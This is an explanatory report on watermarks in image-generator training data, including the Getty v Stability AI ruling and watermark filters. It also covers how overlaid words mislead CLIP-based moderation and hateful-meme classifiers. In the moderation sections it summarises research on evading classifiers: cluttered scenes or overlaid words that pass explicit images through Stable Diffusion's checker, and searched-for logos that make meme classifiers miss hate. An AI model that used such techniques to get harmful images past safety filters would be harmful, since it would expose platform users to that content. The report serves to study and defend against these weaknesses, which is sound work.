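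Suppose an agency's watermark appears on 30% of the training pictures with captions in the style of news photographs, and on 0.1% of those with captions such as "watercolour of a cat". A generator that reproduced these shares exactly would draw the mark on 30% of its pictures for news-style prompts and 0.1% of those for watercolour prompts, even though no user asked for it. A single figure for how often a generator draws a watermark therefore means little unless the prompts are also reported.

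The generator can do this without storing any training picture. When a mark looks much the same on a very large number of photographs, training can build it into the model's weights, just as it builds in what a boat usually looks like.

### What the High Court decided about Getty's marks

Getty alleged that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had scraped millions of its pictures to train the model. Getty dropped several claims shortly before the end of the trial. One was about copying during training, and Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It dropped another, about pictures the model produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Getty kept its claim that normal use of Stable Diffusion in the UK would sometimes produce pictures with its trade marks.

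On 4 November 2025, the court found in Getty's favour on a small part of this claim. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the marks were the words "GETTY IMAGES" and "iSTOCK", and the infringements fell under two provisions of UK trade mark law. One covers identical signs used for identical goods or services, and the other also covers similar signs and goods if there is a likelihood of confusion. The court rejected a further claim about harm to the marks' reputation and didn't rule on passing off, a related claim about misrepresentation.

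CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes specific and quite limited instances of watermarks from early versions of Stability AI's model. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) adds that the infringement was largely confined to particular model versions, ways of accessing them and types of watermark.

On copyright, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy" of its pictures. Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains that the court disagreed because the model's weights don't store the pictures. In December 2025, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* places Getty's appeal hearing in 2026.

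The court ruled on liability and left open much of the technical question of how the model learned the marks. A trade mark claim depends on evidence that a particular version of the model produced a picture containing the sign under realistic use, so Getty didn't have to show which training images had taught the model to draw it. More than 30 pages of the judgment cover how often the model generated watermarks, but the court was deciding whether Getty had proved its case rather than estimating a rate for all users.

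The marks very likely come from Getty pictures in the training data. A later guide, Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, reports that Stability did not deny copying pictures from Getty's library during training. It is less clear how many watermarked pictures a generator must be trained on before it starts to draw the mark, or how closely a prompt must resemble their captions. Researchers could test this by training several generators on the same photographs and varying only the share that carry the mark.

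### How well detectors find watermarks

A watermark detector typically gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the dataset builder removes images that score above a chosen cut-off. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that have a watermark, and *recall* is the share of watermarked images that the detector flags.

LAION-5B comes with a watermark score for each image. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, checked these scores against their own labels for 1,308 random images, of which 176 had a watermark. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, precision was 34% and recall was 51%, so the detector flagged about 264 images, of which 90 had a watermark, and missed the other 86 watermarked images. Removing the flagged images would lower the share of watermarked images only from 13.5% to 8.2%.

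The filter would help a generator only a little. If the detector performed equally well on the news-style pictures in the earlier example, the share with the agency's mark would fall from 30% to about 20%. Large agency marks may be easier to detect than the average watermark, in which case the filter would lower the share further.

Lee and colleagues tested four other detectors on a standard set of watermarked and clean images and on 955 random images from CommonPool, 106 of which had watermarks. Two of them, YOLOv8 and MobileViTv2, are conventional image models trained to find watermarks. The other two, RolmOCR and Gemma 3, are vision-language models that were given a written definition of a watermark.

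| Detector | Precision, standard set | Recall, standard set | Precision, CommonPool | Recall, CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 97% | 96% | 43% | 52% |
| MobileViTv2 | 90% | 87% | 11% | 75% |
| RolmOCR | 99% | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 | 99% | 82% | 41% | 74% |

MobileViTv2 flagged about 75% of the CommonPool images and caught 75% of the watermarks, which is no better than flagging images at random.

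Some loss of precision is unavoidable, because half of the standard set has watermarks, compared with 11% of the CommonPool sample. This difference alone would lower YOLOv8's precision from 97% to about 83%, but it actually fell to 43%. Lee and colleagues examined the errors and found that the detectors tended to flag images that contained any text.

A watermark filter may therefore remove images of signs, posters and packaging. Dataset builders who want to keep these images should check what the filter removes before applying it to a whole dataset.

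### MONET's filters

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built MONET, an open dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training image generators, and took most of its images from LAION and another web collection, COYO. They removed 2.70 million images that scored above 0.34 on their own watermark detector, a cut-off they chose manually. Images just above the cut-off typically had one subtle mark in a corner, while the highest-scoring ones had several. They then used LAION's detector to remove about 0.66 million more.

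Together the two detectors removed about 3% of the images that had reached this stage. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 13.5% that Lee and colleagues found in LAION-5B, because Aubin and colleagues had already removed small images, unattractive images and images from stock-photo sites, and MONET also includes photographs from Flickr and synthetic images. Aubin and colleagues describe the filter without giving its precision or recall, so it is unclear how many watermarks remain.

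The stock-photo filter removed 2.42 million images whose URLs contained the names of known providers. About 60% came from Dreamstime, and 174,541 came from Getty. Most of the images from Unsplash and Pexels, and some from Getty, had no watermark, so a watermark detector would have missed them. But the URL filter can't identify an agency's photograph on a newspaper's website, where a watermark might be the only clue to its source.

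Aubin and colleagues also ran the watermark detectors on synthetic images from three generators before adding the images to MONET. This is a sensible precaution, since a generator that has learned to draw a watermark could reproduce it in images used to train the next generator.

### Losing the owner's notice

A watermark is also a notice that someone claims the picture. Lee and colleagues treat it as one of several ways owners signal how they want their work used. They point out that a copyright notice makes it harder for a defendant in the US to claim ignorance.

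Other signs of a copyright claim are much rarer than watermarks in CommonPool. Among 47.7 million English-captioned images, Lee and colleagues found them in 0.21% of captions, in the visible text of 0.08% of images and in the embedded metadata of 2.28%. Together these covered 2.55% of the images, with very little overlap. Lee and colleagues estimate that 9% to 13% of CommonPool's images have watermarks, so for most of those images the watermark is probably the only sign of a copyright claim.

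Filtering out a watermarked picture keeps that copy out of training, which may be what the owner wants. But the web often has several copies of a photograph, so the dataset may still include one without the watermark that identifies the owner.

Removing duplicates can have the same result. Before filtering for watermarks, Aubin and colleagues grouped near-identical images, including copies that differed only in a watermark, and kept one from each group based on resolution and visual appeal. If they kept an unmarked copy, the detectors had no watermark to detect, and the photograph stayed in MONET. A dataset builder could avoid this by checking every copy for watermarks before choosing one, and dropping the whole group if any copy carries an agency's mark.

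Blurring or cropping out the watermark is worse for the owner, because the model still trains on the photograph but the owner's notice is gone. T-MARS covers text only while scoring an image, so the notice stays in place, but a generator trained on that image could learn to draw the watermark.

Removing the marks also removes evidence of whose work was used. Getty could point to its name in pictures from Stable Diffusion. If Stability had trained the model on unmarked copies of the same photographs, it would have used just as much of Getty's work, but the name would probably not have appeared. Aubin and colleagues state that MONET's filters are not a form of legal clearance. Lee and colleagues recommend that datasets record the web page where each image appeared, which would give people a way to trace the owner of an unmarked image.

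## How do overlaid words move a CLIP-based moderation classifier?

A CLIP-based moderation classifier computes its output from an image's embedding, so overlaid words that change the embedding also change the output. The classifier can miss a harmful image if the words are harmless, or flag a harmless image if the words mention harm. Few researchers have measured how often either error happens in moderation.

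### Three designs

In the simplest design, CLIP compares an image with two texts, one for acceptable content and one for unacceptable content. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) uses this design in Q16, a classifier built to find inappropriate images in datasets. Q16 is named after question 16 in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening.

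They began with handwritten prompts such as "This image is about something negative" and its positive counterpart. They then tuned the two text embeddings on photographs that people had rated as morally good or bad, leaving CLIP itself unchanged. About 60 training photographs were enough for over 90% accuracy, and the full set of 1,506 gave 96.3%. They left out photographs with middling ratings, so ordinary uploads would probably be harder to classify.

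Q16 chooses the text with the higher score, so only the difference between the two scores matters. It flags the image $u$ when

$$u\cdot t_{\text{neg}} - u\cdot t_{\text{pos}} = u\cdot(t_{\text{neg}} - t_{\text{pos}}) > 0$$

Stable Diffusion's safety checker doesn't compare images with any text describing acceptable content. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from the version 1.4 code. The checker computes the CLIP score between each generated image and 17 fixed concepts, and blacks out the image if any score exceeds that concept's threshold. The thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22. These thresholds drop if the image is close to any of three further concepts, all depictions of children.

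The developers published only the embeddings of these concepts. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly by embedding long lists of words and looking for matches. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the checker doesn't screen for violence.

The third design is a linear probe trained on labelled images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lists two moderation classifiers of this type, LAION's NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded. The first was trained on part of LAION-400M and the second on AI-generated images.

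### How far the output moves

The output of a linear probe with weights $\theta$ and a constant $c$ is

$$z = \theta\cdot u + c$$

A logistic function converts $z$ into a probability of harm, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With a cut-off of 50%, the probe flags every image whose $z$ is above zero.

If overlaid words change the embedding from $u$ to $u + \Delta u$, the new output is

$$z' = \theta\cdot(u + \Delta u) + c = z + \theta\cdot\Delta u$$

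The output therefore changes by exactly the dot product of the weight vector and the change in the embedding. A small change along the weight vector can matter more than a large one at right angles to it, which has no effect.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses this change to defend object labels. It estimates the direction that overlaid text adds, then subtracts it, much as Zaigrajew and colleagues did with watermarks.

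The size of $\Delta u$ depends on the picture as well as the words. In the earlier approximation, with a visual part $v$, a written part $w$ of weight $b$ and a length of $L$ before scaling, the change in output is

$$\theta\cdot\Delta u = \left(\frac{1}{L} - 1\right)\theta\cdot v + \frac{b}{L}\,\theta\cdot w$$

The second term is the words' own contribution. The first term usually reduces the picture's contribution, because $L$ is usually greater than 1. Even words whose own contribution is zero could therefore cause a miss if the picture alone scored only just above the cut-off.

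Here is an invented example with only two components that matter. The weights are 10 and −5, and the constant is −3.

| Image and overlay | $u$ | $z$ before | $\Delta u$ | $\theta\cdot\Delta u$ | $z$ after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight, harmless words | (0.40, 0.10) | 0.5 | (−0.05, +0.10) | −1.0 | −0.5 | Miss |
| Classroom, words about violence | (0.15, 0.10) | −2.0 | (+0.25, −0.02) | +2.6 | 0.6 | False alarm |

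The probability of harm falls from 62% to 38% for the fight and rises from 12% to 65% for the classroom. The same calculation works for Q16, with $t_{\text{neg}} - t_{\text{pos}}$ in place of $\theta$.

Stable Diffusion's checker behaves differently because it runs 17 separate tests. It flags a safe image if any one score rises above its threshold, but misses an unsafe image only if every score ends up at or below its threshold.

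Suppose an explicit picture exceeds only one concept's threshold, scoring 0.20 against 0.19. Adding unrelated words with half the weight of the visual part would lower the score to 0.18, and the picture would pass. Suppose instead that a harmless picture scores 0.10 for the same concept, and a word printed on it would score 0.25 on its own. At the same weight, the word would raise the combined score to 0.20, and the checker would block the picture.

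Rando and colleagues found that adding unrelated details to a scene similarly lowered the score, even without overlaid text. This helped explicit images get past the checker, because the embedding of a busy picture is further from any single concept.

### Words that mention harm without showing it

Words in an image can move its embedding towards harmful content even when the picture shows no harm. For example, a newspaper front page may have a headline about a massacre above a photograph of a minister, or a school poster may name the signs of self-harm and give a helpline number. Warning signs have the same problem because they name dangers.

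Counter-speech is probably the hardest case. Someone who posts a photograph of racist graffiti to condemn it reproduces the offending words exactly. The rest of the post may make the purpose clear, but a CLIP classifier has to distinguish condemnation from endorsement using a single vector, and the quoted words may have the largest effect on that vector.

The Q16 classifier has flagged a real image for its words. When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it picked out several objects with offensive writing on them, including a file labelled with the name of a crime against children. The picture didn't show the crime. Flagging it makes sense when documenting a dataset, but deleting it automatically would be harder to justify, because police and court records carry such labels too.

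Even a modest error rate on news, educational or counter-speech posts with words about harm could produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 700. If another 20,000 are such posts, and the words push 10% of them over the cut-off, the platform gets 2,000 false alarms. These numbers are invented, and I know of no published measurement for any of these kinds of post.

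### Harmless pictures with offensive words

Sometimes the words are the only harmful part of an image, as with a slur on a birthday cake. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, studied this problem in image generators, which have become much better at drawing legible text. They gave five generators prompts containing insults, slurs or sexual terms, then ran three kinds of detector on the results. The table shows the share of images each detector caught.

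| Generator | MultiHeaded (CLIP linear probe) | Stable Diffusion's checker | Text recognition and a text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| SD3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The linear probe missed at least 84% of the images from every generator. Its designers trained it to recognise unsafe scenes, so offensive words may shift the embedding a lot (large $\Delta u$) but in directions that barely change the probe's score (small $\theta\cdot\Delta u$).

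Stable Diffusion's checker did better but still missed more than half of the images. It wasn't trained to detect text, and Kumar and colleagues attribute its better performance to CLIP's ability to link images with text. Several of the checker's concepts are sexual or vulgar words, so a printed word can match them directly.

Reading the text separately worked best. The text classifier, Detoxify, recognised every offensive word when given the prompt as text, so it missed words in images because the generator misspelled them or the software misread them. People could still recognise many of the misspelled words. The low rates for SDXL may therefore partly reflect its poor spelling.

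These rates cover only images with offensive words, so they don't measure how many harmless images each detector would flag. A classifier that receives only the transcript also can't tell when the picture makes a word offensive. The name of a disease, for example, is ordinary on a hospital sign but can become a sexual remark beside a picture of people from a particular ethnic group.

### SLANT and the search for misleading logos

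Logos often combine lettering with graphics, and CLIP can associate them with ideas unrelated to the brand. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) built a tool to find such associations. They used CLIP to select the 1% of images in CC12M that best matched descriptions of logos, about 87,000 images. In a sample of 200, about 2% weren't logos.

For a chosen label $T$, the tool pastes each logo $a$ onto a set of $n$ images and counts how often the model $M$ then predicts $T$:

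$$S(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_i \text{ with } a) = T\right]$$

It ranks the logos by this score and keeps the top 50. A person then removes any that actually show what the label names, such as a drawing of a traffic light when the label is "traffic light". The user needs to be able to query the model but doesn't need to know how it works inside.

Qraitem and colleagues tested the logos on three tasks:

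- **Harmfulness.** They searched for logos that made three CLIP-based classifiers, which judge memes on picture and caption together, predict "harmless". With up to four logos on each meme, the accuracy of two classifiers fell close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they caught almost none of the hateful memes.
- **Personal adjectives.** Given photographs of faces, two CLIP models chose between opposites such as "generous" and "greedy". As the number of logos grew, the share of negative choices approached 100%. The logos also shifted the answers of LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP's image encoder.
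- **ImageNet labels.** For four target classes, the logos lowered overall accuracy. They also made the model give the target label to so many other images that its precision for some targets approached zero.

There is no correct answer to whether a face is generous or greedy, so the second test measures how easily a logo can bias a judgement the model shouldn't make.

Randomly chosen logos had little effect on any of the tasks, so the results show what a deliberate search can find and are weak evidence about the typical logo on a web image. They also don't isolate the effect of words, because some of the logos had no lettering.

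In a follow-up, *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched separately for text that didn't exactly match the target label, graphics with text, and graphics without text. The two kinds with text were the most effective, which suggests that lettering explains a good part of the earlier results. The attacks kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on other models, and they also worked on larger encoders and on models trained with DataComp's more carefully chosen data. However, they were tested on recognition tasks, such as estimating a person's age, and not on moderation.

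### What the audits measured

Qu and colleagues tested eight image-safety classifiers on about 10,000 images in 11 categories of harm. They scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The CLIP-based classifiers that covered sexual content scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on it. Scores were much lower for hateful content, where Q16 did best at 0.53, compared with 0.42 for OpenAI's GPT-4V.

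Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and flagged 17% of the safe ones in that category. GPT-4V missed 14% but flagged 43% of the safe ones. These rates and the F1 scores imply that about 43% of the images Q16 flagged were hateful, compared with about 28% for GPT-4V. Some of these errors may involve text, but the audit doesn't separate images with words from images without them. Its robustness tests added noise and small pixel changes, not words.

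*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, also did not test adding words to images. It sent about 600,000 queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and tested seven simple changes to images, such as altering the colours or adding noise. After these changes, all three services passed some images they had previously flagged.

OpenAI's documentation lists hate and harassment as text-only categories in its moderation service, so a website that submits a picture of a hateful sign without a transcript can't rely on the service to check the picture for hate.

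Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, directly measure how overlaid words affect moderation classifiers. Kumar and colleagues tested images with offensive words but didn't compare them with the same images without the words. Wang and colleagues cited CLIP-based hate detectors as a reason to study typographic attacks but tested only object labels.

A direct test would make three copies of each image in a set of safe and unsafe images, one with words about harm, one with harmless words of the same length, and one with a blank patch of the same size. Researchers could report how much the classifier's output changed and what share of images crossed the cut-off in each direction. The set should include news, health information and counter-speech, because an average over ordinary photographs would hide errors on these images.

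### Text reading, second detectors and human review

A separate text reader gives the moderation system the actual words, which a CLIP embedding captures only partly. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extracts the text from an image and passes it, along with several descriptions of the picture, to a language model that compares them with the platform's written rules. Because the model receives both the words and the context, it has a better chance of distinguishing a slur from a news report about one. Bao and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 54.3% over existing methods, but their system also enlarges details and prompts the model to describe implied meanings, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of reading text.

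A platform could also score each image twice, once as uploaded and once with the text covered. If covering the text lowers the score sharply, the words caused most of the original score, and the platform should judge the image by its transcribed text. If the score rises, the words may have been hiding a harmful picture. The platform would still need to read the text it covers, because in some images the words are the harmful part. For the same reason, it would need a separate text reader if it used the repaired encoder that Hufe and colleagues offer for safety-critical uses, which ignores words.

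A moderation system with two detectors can flag an image when either detector flags it, or only when both do. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) uses the first rule, labeling an image unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flags it. For two hypothetical detectors that each miss 30% of harmful images and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, with independent errors, the first rule cuts misses to 9% but raises false alarms to 19%. The second rule cuts false alarms to 1% but raises misses to 51%.

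Two CLIP-based detectors are unlikely to make independent errors, since the same words can mislead both. The high transfer rates between models in the 2025 study by Qraitem and colleagues support this. NudeNet isn't built on CLIP, so its errors are more likely to be independent of Q16's. But the two mostly detect different kinds of harm, so combining them does more to widen coverage than to catch either one's errors. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.67 for the pair on the categories it covers.

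The Q16 classifier flagged 40,501 ImageNet images, about 3% of the total, and the most common classes among them were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Most of these are legitimate pictures for training an object classifier. Schramowski and colleagues therefore recommend that human reviewers, who can take context into account, inspect and document what Q16 finds instead of deleting it automatically.

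The three people who labelled the images for *UnsafeBench* agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance.

Alecci and colleagues recommend sending uncertain and high-risk cases to further checks. In the invented linear-probe example, sending every image with a probability between 30% and 70% to a reviewer would catch both the fight at 38% and the classroom at 65%. A stronger overlay could push the fight below 30%, where no reviewer would see it. Platforms that rely on human review therefore also need to check a random sample of the images their classifier has passed.

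## Are hateful-meme classifiers robust to changes in the caption text?

Hateful-meme classifiers are not reliably robust to changes in the caption text. Many receive the caption twice, in the image and as a separate transcript, and the effect depends heavily on which copy changes. A missing or garbled transcript can make these classifiers much less accurate. Changes to the lettering in the image did little harm on average to three older classifiers, none of which uses CLIP. Newer vision-language models do little better than guessing on a 2026 benchmark that includes altered lettering among many other difficulties.

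### Why a classifier can't ignore the caption

When a clock has a note reading "taxi" beside it, covering the note gives the right label, but a meme's meaning often depends on the picture and the words together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is harmless over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk.

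Their dataset, Hateful Memes, contains 10,000 memes. Annotators took captions from real memes on US social media and placed them over licensed stock photographs with similar content. They labelled a meme hateful if it attacked people, directly or indirectly, for characteristics such as religion, race or disability. For each hateful meme, they looked for *benign confounders*, which are harmless memes made by minimally changing the picture or the caption. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined, 10% are hateful because of the picture or the caption alone, 40% are benign confounders and 10% are other harmless memes.

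Another of Kiela and colleagues' examples shows why a classifier has to combine the two parts. They describe three of these four memes, and the fourth (the crowd with "hate") follows the same logic:

| Picture | "look how many people love you" | "look how many people hate you" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed in an empty landscape | Mean | Harmless |
| Crowd of people | Harmless | Mean |

Suppose a classifier scores the picture and the caption separately, adds the two scores, and flags the meme if the total is above zero. The two mean memes contain the same two pictures and two captions as the two harmless ones, so the totals for each pair add up to the same number. To classify all four memes correctly, that number would have to be positive for the mean pair and zero or less for the harmless pair, which is impossible, so the classifier must get at least one meme wrong.

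Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Kiela and colleagues' text-only classifier reached 62.8%, their picture-only classifiers about 53%, and their best combined model 69.5%. Trained annotators reached 84.7%.

### How Hate-CLIPper combines the two

*Hate-CLIPper* (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) builds a classifier on CLIP's two encoders without changing them. The image encoder processes the whole meme, and the text encoder processes a transcript of the caption. CLIP learned from captions that usually match their images, but meme captions often don't, so the classifier adds a trainable projection layer that maps each embedding to a vector of 1,024 numbers.

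The next step multiplies every number in the image vector $p_i$ by every number in the text vector $p_t$:

$$R = p_i \otimes p_t$$

The result is a *feature interaction matrix* with about a million entries, each combining one picture feature with one text feature. A small neural network uses these entries to output the probability that the meme is hateful. A version that needs less computation keeps only the 1,024 diagonal entries, which are the products of matching features. Their sum is the dot product of the two vectors, much like a CLIP score.

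Kumar and Nandakumar measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random hateful meme a higher score than a random harmless one, expressed here as a percentage. The table shows the version of each method that did best on the test set:

| Way of combining picture and text | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the two vectors end to end | 78.60 | 83.80 | 8.1 million |
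| Attention method from MOMENTA, an earlier CLIP-based classifier | 79.51 | 83.35 | 8.7 million |
| Hate-CLIPper, full matrix | 82.62 | 85.12 | 1.1 billion |
| Hate-CLIPper, diagonal only | 81.55 | 85.80 | 5 million |

Kumar and Nandakumar report 85.80 as their main result and compare it with a human AUROC of 82.65. The validation scores would have favoured the full matrix, so its 85.12 is the fairer figure. They give no accuracy to compare with the annotators' 84.7%. They also used the original test set of 1,000 memes, whereas the later competition set includes extra confounders. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the competition set's creators chose these confounders because an existing model failed on them.

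The way annotators wrote the confounders may also have helped. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) reports that annotators made most hateful memes harmless by replacing the caption with a description of the picture. A classifier could therefore learn to treat any caption that describes its picture as harmless. CLIP is well suited to detecting whether a caption matches a picture, which requires no understanding of hate.

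### When the transcript and the pixels disagree

The caption enters Hate-CLIPper twice, because the image encoder can read the words in the picture and the text encoder receives the transcript. If the image embedding is again roughly a visual part $v$ plus a written part $w$, with weights $a$ and $b$, and the projection $P$ is linear, then apart from an overall scale

$$R \propto a\,(Pv)\otimes p_t + b\,(Pw)\otimes p_t$$

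The first term combines the picture with the transcript, and this combination is what makes a meme hateful. The second combines the words in the picture with the same words in the transcript. Altered lettering in the image mainly changes the second term, while an error in the transcript changes both, so a transcript error should usually harm the classifier's performance more.

Training on Hateful Memes doesn't prepare a classifier for transcription errors. The tool that annotators used to build the memes recorded each caption, so the transcript always matches the picture. Real memes come without a transcript, so *Memes in the Wild* (2021) extracted their text with text-recognition software.

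Kumar and Nandakumar detected the text in each meme image, covered it with the average colour or filled the area in from its surroundings, and then trained the classifier as usual. They report, without giving figures, that this and several other variations produced the same or slightly worse results. This suggests that the text in the image adds little when the transcript is correct. It doesn't show whether the image text or the transcript would have more influence on the classifier if they contradicted each other.

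The closest evidence comes from Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*. They removed the transcripts from some test memes about COVID-19 and left the pictures, where the captions presumably stayed visible. They tested MOMENTA and two classifiers of their own, which also use CLIP embeddings. One of these fuses the picture and text embeddings before classifying them. The other passes each embedding separately through the same small network and adds the two outputs. These are the F1 scores for harmful versus harmless:

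| Test memes with a transcript | MOMENTA | Fused embeddings | Separate embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.8 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| 50% | 63.5 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| 10% | 43.0 | 17.3 | 61.0 |

Without transcripts, the classifier with separate embeddings did much better than the fused classifier, so CLIP's image embedding contains useful information that the fused classifier fails to use when the transcript is missing. But adding two outputs fails on the tumbleweed memes, unless the image encoder itself combines the picture with the words in the image. Breiteneder and colleagues didn't test on Hateful Memes, where the confounders might expose this weakness.

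They also replaced the supplied transcripts with the output of PaddleOCR, a free program for text recognition. On a harder version of the task with three levels of harm, MOMENTA's score fell from 52.1 to 40.8, and the score of the classifier with separate embeddings fell from 54.2 to 50.0. PaddleOCR's word error rate on the memes was 52%, but some of those errors may be mistakes in the reference transcripts, which the dataset's creators also produced with software.

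None of these experiments tests a transcript that is fluent rather than garbled but has a different meaning from the words in the picture, such as harmless text that an uploader supplies with a hateful picture. A platform could guard against this by transcribing the picture itself and sending any large mismatch with the supplied text to a reviewer.

### Edits that keep the hate and edits that remove it

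A classifier that changes its answer after an edit hasn't necessarily made a mistake. If the edit makes a hateful meme harmless, the answer should change:

| Edit to a hateful meme | Classifier still answers "hateful" | Classifier now answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the hateful meaning | Correct | Miss |
| Removes the hateful meaning | False alarm | Correct |

Suppose researchers edit 100 hateful memes that a classifier had caught, and its answer changes for 30 of them. If 20 of the edits removed the hate and the classifier correctly changed its answer for all 20, it missed 10 of the 80 memes that were still hateful, an error rate of 12.5% rather than 30%. Researchers therefore need people to relabel the memes after editing.

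A good test includes caption edits that keep a meme's meaning and edits that change it. A classifier that ignored captions would pass every test where the meaning stays the same, but fail on every confounder with a new caption. *Labels or Input?* (2025) adds 2,479 neutral versions of memes to the Hateful Memes dataset, which tests whether a classifier labels a meme as harmless once the hateful content is gone. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) also rewrites hateful memes to make them harmless.

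### HateProof

*HateProof* (Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues, 2023) tested three classifiers on memes with edits meant to preserve their message. The classifiers were UNITER, VisualBERT and a combination of the text model RoBERTa with the image model ResNet. The memes came from the datasets Hateful Memes, HarMeme (COVID-19 and US politics) and MAMI (misogyny).

They applied nine alterations, some to the text, some to the whole picture and some to both. The table gives the average loss in macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes) across all three classifiers, calculated from the paper's individual results. The paper calls the losses percentage differences but doesn't make clear whether they are relative.

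| Class of alteration | Hateful Memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −0.4 (a slight gain) | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Whole picture | 2.5 | 5.3 | 12.9 |
| Both | 2.5 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

The largest single loss was 28.2, on HarMeme, although the abstract mentions losses only as high as 10%.

The small losses on Hateful Memes are weak evidence of robustness, because the classifiers scored only 61 to 64 before any alteration and their scores had little room to fall. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran Google's text-recognition software again on every altered meme. This is realistic, but a change to the picture could then alter the transcript too. The larger losses from whole-picture changes may therefore come partly from misread captions.

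Aggarwal and colleagues then tried to make UNITER more robust in two ways. In contrastive learning, the model trains on altered copies of each meme and learns to give the original and the copy similar embeddings. In adversarial training, the software adds small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the picture or the words, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. They also averaged the predictions of the two resulting models. In this table, a positive number means a better score on the altered memes:

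| Dataset | UNITER's average loss | Contrastive learning | Adversarial training | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.8 | −0.1 | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| HarMeme | 9.9 | −1.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| MAMI | 3.0 | −7.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

On Hateful Memes, the gain was larger than the loss, so adversarial training may have improved the classifier in general instead of repairing a specific weakness. On HarMeme, where the losses were largest, the best method recovered less than a tenth of them. Every method worsened the results on MAMI, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to the dataset's poor image quality.

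### Detectors built on vision-language models

Detectors have changed since *HateProof*. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes multimodal language models as widely used for finding hateful memes. These models can read a caption directly from the image, but some systems still provide it separately as text. For example, *Yuvion VL* (2026) includes both the image and its caption text in its prompt for hateful memes.

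*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on a new benchmark. It has 500 base memes of 25 kinds, including memes with disguised wording, ironic memes and harmless memes that condemn hate. Each base meme has ten versions that differ only in the group they mention. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The first three models were further trained on Hateful Memes.

| Model | Hateful Memes | FBHM | FBHM after steering |
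|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 45.5 | 74.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73.1 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 54.3 | 41.4 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 52.4 | Not possible |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 50.2 | Not possible |

Two-thirds of the FBHM test memes are hateful, so flipping a coin would score about 49. Most of the 25 kinds test something other than caption changes, so the overall drop doesn't measure robustness to those changes alone. The two commercial models are small versions, and larger ones might do better.

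Bhaskar and colleagues found that altered lettering was the largest source of false alarms for every model whose errors they analysed. They suggest that the models misread the harmless part of the caption but still recognise the name of the group, and flag the meme because of that name. The models also often flagged posts that condemned hate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists over-sensitivity to keywords among the errors of vision-language models on memes. So changes to a caption can cause false alarms as well as misses, and the false alarms affect people who mention a targeted group without attacking it.

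The last column shows a remedy called steering, which adds a learned vector to the model's internal state at each layer and leaves its weights unchanged. Bhaskar and colleagues learned the vectors from 500 FBHM memes. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same memes raised Qwen's score by less than one point, while steering raised it by 29 points without lowering its score on Hateful Memes. But the training memes came from the same 25 kinds as the test memes, so steering may work less well on other kinds. It also requires access to a model's internal state, which the commercial models don't provide. After steering, Qwen still wrongly flagged some harmless memes with altered lettering as hateful, though fewer than before.

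## Why do CLIP-guided generators write the prompt into the picture?

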